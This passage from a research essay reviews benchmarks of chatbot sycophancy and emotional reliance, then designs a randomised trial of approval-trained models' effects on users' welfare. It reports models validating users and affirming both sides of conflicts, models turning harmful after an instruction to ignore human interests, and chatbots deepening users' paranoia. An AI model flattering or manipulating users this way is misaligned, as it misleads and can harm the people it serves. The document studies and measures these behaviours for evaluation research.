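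*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measures social sycophancy more broadly than the *Science* study did. It compares 11 models with people who had answered the same 3,027 requests for advice.

| Behaviour | Models | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Validates the user's feelings or perspective | 72% | 22% |
| Avoids giving direct guidance | 84% | 21% |
| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 88% | 60% |

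Some of this may be ordinary tact, and Cheng and colleagues agree that how much is appropriate depends on the context. Tact less easily explains the results of their fourth measure. They took 1,591 conflicts in which Reddit users had judged that the narrator was not in the wrong, and had GPT-4o retell each from the other person's point of view. On average, models told both narrators that they were not in the wrong in 48% of cases. GPT-5.4-mini's 25% in the study by Naveed and Fain apparently comes from the same pairs. GPT-4o may have made some wrongdoers sound more reasonable than they were, which would inflate both figures.

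This benchmark has more relevant human evidence supporting it than the others do. The *Science* experiments, by some of the same researchers, showed that an extremely affirming model changes what people intend to do. But the experiments compared two extremes, so a developer can't use them to estimate how much a 10-point improvement on the benchmark would benefit users.

Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025), in *INTIMA*, tested four models on 368 prompts based on 31 behaviours seen in users of AI companions. All four reinforced companionship much more often than they set boundaries. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) repeats the test with three judges instead of one. The three judges gave three different labels in only 1.57% of cases, compared with the 22% expected if they had chosen among the three labels at random. The labels therefore look consistent, but researchers who use them to measure welfare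 still have to assume that reinforcing companionship is bad for people. Kaffee and colleagues note that emotional support also matters for well-being.

HumaneBench, from the Silicon Valley group Building Humane Technology, tests how easily someone can turn a model against its users. Digital Watch's *New benchmark tests chatbot impact on well-being* describes 800 prompts on subjects such as body image and unhealthy attachment, which the group gave to 15 models. According to the news site ForkLog, all 15 behaved acceptably by default, but 67% became harmful after a simple instruction to ignore human interests. GPT-5, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 did not become harmful. This result is useful if an app developer might give such an instruction, but it does little to show which of two ordinary releases would be better for users.

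*Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, from MIT Media Lab, describes the largest of these tests, with 809 measures and 48,540 simulated conversations. Ten models showed desirable behaviour in 68.7% of tests and avoided undesirable behaviour in 53.1%. In emotional conversations, they avoided encouraging the user to keep talking only 1.7% of the time. The simulated users pushed for bad behaviour, so this is a stress test, not an estimate of everyday behaviour. MIT Media Lab calls its measures behavioural proxies and says linking them to real outcomes is an essential next step. No one seems to have done this yet for any of the five benchmarks.

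### What OpenAI publishes

OpenAI publishes scores for emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy dependence on or attachment to ChatGPT. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced the test in October 2025. A language model grades answers in difficult conversations, and the score is the percentage of answers with no content that OpenAI's policy disallows. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* reports that an update to GPT-5 raised the score from 50% to 97%.

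A few weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reported scores of 69% and 99% for what appear to be the same two versions, reducing the improvement from 47 points to 30. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns against comparing scores from different cards because the company keeps revising its policies, graders and test conversations. Within that card, GPT-6 Astra does better than GPT-5.6 Sol on emotional reliance among users under 18.

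The GPT-5.1 card also contains a rare case of two proxies giving conflicting results. GPT-5.1 Thinking scored slightly worse than its predecessor on the emotional reliance test (78.5% against 81.2%), but it gave fewer undesired answers of this kind in a live A/B test, and OpenAI had high statistical confidence in that result. OpenAI explains that the emotional reliance test uses very long, near-worst-case conversations, while the live measurement reflects what people actually talk about. The new model may therefore be better for most users and worse for the few in the most trouble. Alternatively, the 2.7-point drop may be noise, since the card gives no margin of error.

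Both measurements count undesired answers, so neither can show how users fared. OpenAI also estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. This estimate counts users instead of answers, but it still doesn't measure their welfare.

OpenAI could use the A/B tests it already runs to check how well its scores predict users' welfare. If, a month later, it asked a sample of users in each test about their loneliness, regrets and time with friends, each update would add a point to a graph like the one the four invented updates would form.

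## Designing a trial that could detect the gap

No published experiment seems to have trained one model in two ways, let people use the resulting versions as they liked, and followed those people for months. Ibrahim and colleagues came closest with a three-week trial, but they used written instructions to make their model sycophantic and fixed its use at 12 sessions of 7 to 20 turns. A better trial could be modeled on the NIH feeding trial, which measured pleasantness, intake and weight separately.

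### The feeding trial, part by part

| Feeding trial | Chatbot trial | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Two menus with matched nutrients | Two models that do equally well on tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding | A less capable model could lower approval and welfare together |
| Free eating | Free use, with no minimum | Required use hides differences in how much people want the model |
| Pleasantness of the first bite | Ratings of randomly chosen conversations, from the first week to the last | Early ratings partly reflect novelty |
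| Weight of food eaten | Minutes of use and days on which people return | Logs are more accurate than memory |
| Body weight and fat | Mental health, relationships, judgement and life satisfaction | No single measure covers welfare |
| Hospital ward | A study app, plus software that blocks other chatbots | People could otherwise use a different model |

Kirk and colleagues checked their steered models on 12 standard tests, and most scores stayed within 2–5% of the unsteered model's. A trial of training methods could set a similar limit in advance. Researchers should not equalise the length or warmth of answers, though, because if training on approval affects people partly by making answers warmer, equalising warmth would remove some of the effect they want to measure.

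### Where the comparison fails

There is no agreed measure of how well a person's life is going, as there is for weight, so the trial needs several welfare outcomes, each reported separately. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) recommends that researchers specify in advance what would count as an adverse change, and why. Most questionnaires rely on people's own reports, which a flattering model might distort. With permission, researchers could ask each participant's friend or relative how the participant is doing, without saying which model the participant has.

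A chat model adapts to each user, but researchers can still hold constant the model, its standing instructions and its rules for remembering users. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) treats model updates during a study as a threat to validity and advises fixing the version. The main analysis should compare everyone assigned to one model with everyone assigned to the other, whatever they talked about. To see how the models differed in practice, researchers can send a sample of participants' messages to both models and compare the answers.

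Extra calories have a fairly predictable effect on weight, but extra time with a chatbot could be spent doing useful work or procrastinating. Researchers should therefore sort usage time by purpose and ask people each month how much of their use they wish they had avoided. They should also randomise people who use chatbots mainly for work separately from those who use them mainly for personal matters, so that each model gets the same mix of users.

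### One model trained two ways

The trial starts with a chat model trained on example answers but not on preferences. Several thousand volunteers use it for their own questions. Occasionally, the app shows two answers to a message and continues the conversation with one picked at random. For half of these pairs, the volunteer says immediately which answer is better. For the other half, the volunteer decides four weeks later, after rereading the conversation and describing what happened next. The volunteer needs this reminder because delay improves a judgement only if the person has learned something in the meantime, as the shopping experiment with hindsight feedback suggested.

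Researchers then train one reward model on the immediate choices and another on the delayed ones. They use each to train a separate copy of the chat model, producing an "immediate model" and a "delayed model".

The delayed choices will be harder to learn from. Anderson and colleagues describe a credit-assignment problem in which feedback becomes sparser and noisier the longer one waits for it. Some volunteers won't return, and others won't know whether the answer or something else caused the outcome. This could leave researchers comparing strong training with weak training, so they should train both models on the same number of choices and stop each at the same KL divergence from the starting model.

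Before the main trial, a few hundred people should try both models. If they don't prefer the immediate model on the spot, the training has not produced the extra appeal the trial is meant to study, and there is little point in running it.

| Feature | Specification |
|---|---|
| Participants | Adults who use a chatbot most days and would accept any of the three assignments |
| Groups | The immediate model, the delayed model, or no AI for eight weeks |
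| Blinding | Participants, survey staff and analysts don't know who has which model |
| Access | Free and unlimited, on phone and computer |
| Length | Six months of use, with a final survey three months after access ends |
| Approval | Average rating of randomly chosen conversations |
| Engagement | Minutes and days of use per month |
| Primary welfare outcomes, at six months | Depression and anxiety, loneliness, life satisfaction, and accuracy on a test of everyday decisions |

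Participants should know that the two models had different training, but not which one they have. People in the group without AI will know they have none, so comparisons with that group are more open to bias. One partial remedy is to have the other two groups give up AI for the first day. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, the control group deactivated their accounts for one week for much the same reason. Because everyone in that study deactivated an account, people had less reason to give the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

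*Long-term Measurements* (2026) observes that randomised trials can isolate causes but may make conversations less natural. Giving participants free access reduces this problem but may also change the result, because *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* suggests that people benefit less from emotional support they did not choose.

People with free access to one chatbot will still be tempted to use others. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, where people gave up AI for two weeks, only 81% of those who finished had fully complied, even though doing so earned them an $80 bonus. If a third of participants' chatbot use went to other products and effects were proportional to use, a true difference of 0.05 standard deviations would be measured as 0.033, and the trial would need 2.25 times as many people to detect it. Blocking software and a monthly check of participants' other accounts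 are therefore worth their cost.

After six months, researchers close the study app. For the next four weeks, they record how often people try to open it and how much tedious clicking they will do to earn another hour with their model. Repeated attempts and a lot of clicking would be better evidence of dependence than sadness about losing the model, especially if people also say they would rather not go back. The survey two months later shows whether any difference in welfare lasts.

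### Which results would count against the gap

ΔW is welfare with the immediate model minus welfare with the delayed model, in standard deviations. Suppose researchers decide beforehand that a difference below 0.05 is too small to matter.

| Approval or engagement with the immediate model | Interval for ΔW | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | Entirely below 0 | A gap, with a loss of welfare |
| Higher | Includes 0 and stays below 0.05 | A gap in which people like or use the model more without a benefit large enough to matter |
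| Higher | Entirely above 0 | Evidence against a gap |
| Higher | Includes 0 and extends to 0.05 or beyond | Undecided |
| Not higher | Any | No test of the gap, since there was no extra appeal or use |

The trial would give the most convincing evidence against the gap if people liked the immediate model more and it improved at least one welfare outcome without worsening any other by 0.05 or more. If it improved mood but worsened judgement, whether that counted as a gap would depend on the account of welfare.

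A result in the second row would also be evidence against the stronger claim that approval training harms the average user, provided the interval stayed above −0.05.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers a template for stating such results without exaggeration. For this trial, the statement might read, "Among adults who volunteered, assignment to the immediate model changed loneliness by [stated amount] over six months, compared with assignment to the delayed model." Any claim about teenagers, other models or several years of use would need further evidence.

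### Why each person should use only one model

A chatbot trial that copied the NIH's crossover design could badly underestimate lasting effects.

Suppose model X raises loneliness by 4 points, model Y has no effect, and half of X's effect persists into the next period. People who use X and then Y are 4 points lonelier in the first period and 2 in the second, a difference of 2. People who use Y and then X show the full difference of 4. The average is 3, so the crossover trial underestimates the effect by a quarter. If all of the effect persisted, perhaps because people had lost touch with friends, the estimate would be 2, half the true effect.

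Carry-over is plausible, because in the trial by Zhao and colleagues the reduction in loneliness persisted two weeks after people could use AI again. By then, people who had taken the long break also felt more competent and autonomous, although neither difference had been significant when the break ended. A two-week washout would therefore be too short, but a longer period without AI may itself change how lonely people are.

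Crossovers still work for outcomes that fade within hours, such as mood after a conversation. For friendships and habits, giving each person one model is safer.

### Randomising the amount of use

Minutes of use are an outcome in the main trial because the models may differ in how much people want to use them. Measuring how extra minutes affect people requires a separate experiment that randomly assigns them to different amounts of use.

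One method is encouragement. Researchers offer a random half of users money to cut down, leave everyone free to choose, and calculate

effect per minute = difference in welfare between the groups / difference in daily minutes.

For example, if the half offered money averages 20 minutes of use a day and the other half averages 30, and their loneliness scores are 39.8 and 40.0, each extra daily minute adds 0.2 / 10 = 0.02 points. This assumes that the offer affects loneliness only by changing use. Extra money might cheer people up by itself, so the other half should receive a similar amount with no conditions. The estimate applies only to people whose use changed because of the offer.

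Encouragement works best when people respond strongly. The Facebook experiment offered people $150 to stay off Facebook for six weeks, and the share using it on a given day fell to 15–20%, compared with about 90% in the control group. If an offer reduced chatbot use by only a third, and effects were proportional to use, researchers would need nine times as many people as if everyone stopped completely.

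The alternative is a cap that stops the app after, for example, 20 minutes a day. This gives researchers more control but affects only heavy users. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper on MIT's ChatGPT trial, reports average use of 5.3 minutes a day and a maximum of 27.7. A 20-minute cap would have made almost no difference in that trial, so a study of caps has to recruit people who already spend hours with a chatbot.

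With either method, the result depends on what people do with the time they gain. People who left Facebook spent about three quarters of that time on other apps, and those who left Instagram spent essentially all of theirs that way. If capped users switch to another AI companion, the experiment will measure the effect of switching rather than of using AI less.

### What each comparator can answer

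Comparing the trial's two models helps a developer decide how to train a product, but both models could be bad for people. The group without AI helps detect that. Researchers could use other comparators to answer different questions.

| Comparator | Question it answers | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Another version of the model | Which version should a company release? | Both may help or both may harm |
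| No AI | Are current users better off with access? | People know their group and replace AI with something else |
| A waiting list | Does it help people who would otherwise wait for treatment? | Waiting may make people feel worse |
| A journal or word games | Does it do more than another daily routine? | The routine may have effects of its own |
| A person | Should someone talk to a chatbot or to a human? | A stranger, a friend and a therapist differ greatly |
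| Whatever people normally do | What happens as more people adopt AI? | Normal behaviour varies and changes |

Tappin illustrates the waiting-list problem with Therabot, a chatbot designed to treat mental illness. In a four-week trial, it improved symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders compared with a waiting list. That is the right comparison for patients who face months of waiting, but it doesn't support the suggestion in press coverage that Therabot rivals a human therapist.

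Tappin adds that what people would otherwise do may change as AI spreads. For example, the friend someone would once have phoned may now be busy talking to a chatbot. A trial that takes AI away from randomly chosen individuals can't measure this, because the people around them still have it. Researchers would have to randomise whole groups, such as university halls of residence.

Going without AI for six months would be impractical for many people, so the proposed trial asks for only eight weeks. Paying 1,000 people the $40 a week that Zhao and colleagues paid would cost $320,000. The comparison would cover only people willing to give up AI for that payment, so the trial should require everyone to be willing to do so before assigning them to groups.

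### How many people the trial needs

The NIH trial needed only 20 people because its effect on intake was very large. The 508 kcal difference was roughly equal to its standard deviation across people. Effects on welfare are likely to be far smaller. Leaving Facebook or Instagram improved emotional state by only about 0.05 standard deviations, and the difference between two versions of one chatbot may be smaller than the difference between having an app and not having it. Designing the trial to detect an effect of 0.05 standard deviations is therefore quite ambitious, but an effect of that size is still plausible.

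For two equal groups, the number of people in each is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²,

where d is the difference in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. For d = 0.05, this gives 2 × 7.85 / 0.0025, or about 6,280 people per group.

Surveying participants before the trial reduces the required sample size, n, because much of the variation in final scores was there at the start. If initial and final scores have a correlation of r, researchers can multiply n by 1 − r², which is 0.51 when r = 0.7.

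| Difference to detect (standard deviations) | People per group | People per group if r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | about 390 | about 200 |
| 0.10 | about 1,570 | about 800 |
| 0.05 | about 6,280 | about 3,200 |
| 0.02 | about 39,200 | about 20,000 |

A correlation of 0.7 between loneliness at the start and loneliness after six months is a reasonable assumption. In the MIT trial, each extra point of loneliness at the start predicted 0.88 points more after four weeks, and the link would probably be weaker after six months.

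Testing four welfare outcomes increases the chance of at least one false positive. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a threshold of p < 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects, which is also strict enough to account for the four tests. This threshold raises the required sample from 3,200 to about 5,430 people per model, and researchers should use 99.5% confidence intervals to interpret the results. If a quarter of participants drop out, the trial must recruit about 7,200 people per model.

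The group without AI can be smaller. If it starts with 1,000 people and 750 remain, the trial could detect a difference of about 0.08 standard deviations between this group and either model's group at the usual 5% significance level. The total is about 15,500 people, fewer than the 19,857 in the Facebook experiment.

Dropout could bias the result as well as shrink the sample. If the loneliest 2% of one group left and nobody left the other, the difference in average loneliness would shift by about 0.05 standard deviations, as much as the effect the trial is designed to detect. This is a worst case, but completion rates in the Facebook experiment differed by about two percentage points between the two groups. Long studies can lose far more people. Only 37% of the Character.AI users surveyed by Zhang and colleagues returned after a year. Researchers should pay people to answer the surveys even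 if they have stopped using the app, and spend more on finding participants who stop responding than on recruiting extra ones.

### Harms too rare for the trial

A trial of this size can detect small changes in averages but could easily miss severe harm to very few people. For example, Anderson and colleagues describe reports of users whose paranoia grew during long exchanges with a chatbot until they were hospitalized against their will or jailed.

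Suppose 2,000 people use a model and none has such a crisis. If the true rate were p, the probability of seeing no cases would be (1 − p)^2000. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.0015, so the trial can't rule out rates up to about 0.15%, the upper limit at 95% confidence. Among 100 million users, that rate would mean 150,000 crises. With no events among n people, the upper limit is about 3/n, so even a trial of 7,200 people would have an upper limit of 0.04%, or about one in 2,400.

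Comparing two models is harder still. Researchers would need about 235,000 people per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from one case in 10,000 to two in 10,000.

Researchers will therefore have to look for rare harms in other ways. Hospitals could record chatbot use when they admit someone with psychosis, and researchers could compare these patients' earlier use with that of similar people who stayed well. This case-control method needs far fewer people because it starts with those who had a crisis. But someone who is becoming ill may use a chatbot more, so researchers would need dated logs to tell which came first. Developers could also release a new model to users in stages and look for an increase in crises at each stage. Tests with simulated users can show that a model encourages delusions, but not how often real people would be harmed.

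### Consent, safety and minors

The proposed trial is defensible because nobody knows which model is better for people, and people already use products trained partly on immediate approval. If researchers knew that one model was worse for people, it would be unethical to give it to them. Before participants consent, researchers should still tell them that one model might flatter them, that they may become attached to it, and that they will lose access to it after six months. Researchers should also get separate consent before anyone reads participants' conversations.

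Kirk and colleagues gave participants a button to report harm and end a session, along with weekly educational material and a longer explanation at the end. People pressed the button only for technical problems, and 93% said they had enjoyed the study. These are good precautions, but a button helps only people who realise that something is wrong, and someone may be very happy with a model that has convinced them of a conspiracy theory. The trial should add automatic checks for danger, monthly screening for depression and a clinician who can contact participants. An independent board should see the results by group as they come in and be able to stop the trial.

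Excluding everyone with a history of mental illness would make the trial safer but less useful, since these may be the people most at risk. A reasonable compromise is to exclude people in acute crisis or with current psychosis, and to admit lonely or mildly depressed people but monitor them more closely. People who depend on AI because of a disability should not be in a trial that might take it away.

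The UK trial and the Facebook experiment both excluded minors, but a survey cited by Ibrahim and colleagues found that 12% of American teens turn to chatbots for personal support. Effects on adults may not carry over to teenagers, who are still learning how friendships work. Researchers could recruit teenagers who already use a chatbot and randomly give half of them a version with a protective change, such as less flattery or a reminder to stop at bedtime. This would require a parent's permission and the teenager's own agreement. No teenager would get a more flattering model than before, and the trial could still show whether reducing flattery helps.

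### Adding welfare to product tests

Developers already run the most expensive part of such a trial. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes randomised tests of every model update on real users, with engagement as the outcome. One of its measures is an average over only the people who used the product during the test. An update that drove away light users could raise this average even if nobody used the product more. Companies should therefore read the average alongside the share of people who remain active.

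In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) analyse 27 experiments on an AI assistant at Meta, each measuring engagement over seven days. They also built a system that predicts an experiment's results before any user sees the new version of the assistant. It scores a model's answers to 4,832 fixed examples by how likely they are to bring the user back within six hours, then converts the scores into a predicted change in engagement. In eight later experiments, it never predicted a significant change in the opposite direction to the actual change.

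The same approach could in principle predict welfare, but only after many experiments had measured it. Li and colleagues warn that a poorly chosen training label yields "a precise score for the wrong construct". A user might return within six hours because the answer was useful or because it failed to solve the problem.

Adding welfare outcomes to a trial would take relatively few users. Suppose a company tests two versions on 500,000 people each, and 2% agree to answer surveys before the test and three months later. The company would then have 10,000 people per version, well above the 3,200 needed to detect a difference of 0.05 in one outcome. It should invite people and collect their first answers before assigning versions, so that the groups start comparable. It should also keep them on the same version for all three months, because most changes in friendships or mental health take longer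 than a seven-day test.

The most informative product test would give some users an update trained with their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and give others the same update trained without those ratings.

Companies may be reluctant to publish evidence that a popular feature makes users lonelier. A chatbot company could accept the terms Meta accepted for the Facebook and Instagram study. Unpaid outside academics had the final say over the analysis plan, the analysis and the text, and Meta could not block publication. Meta recruited participants and supplied data that no outsider could have collected.
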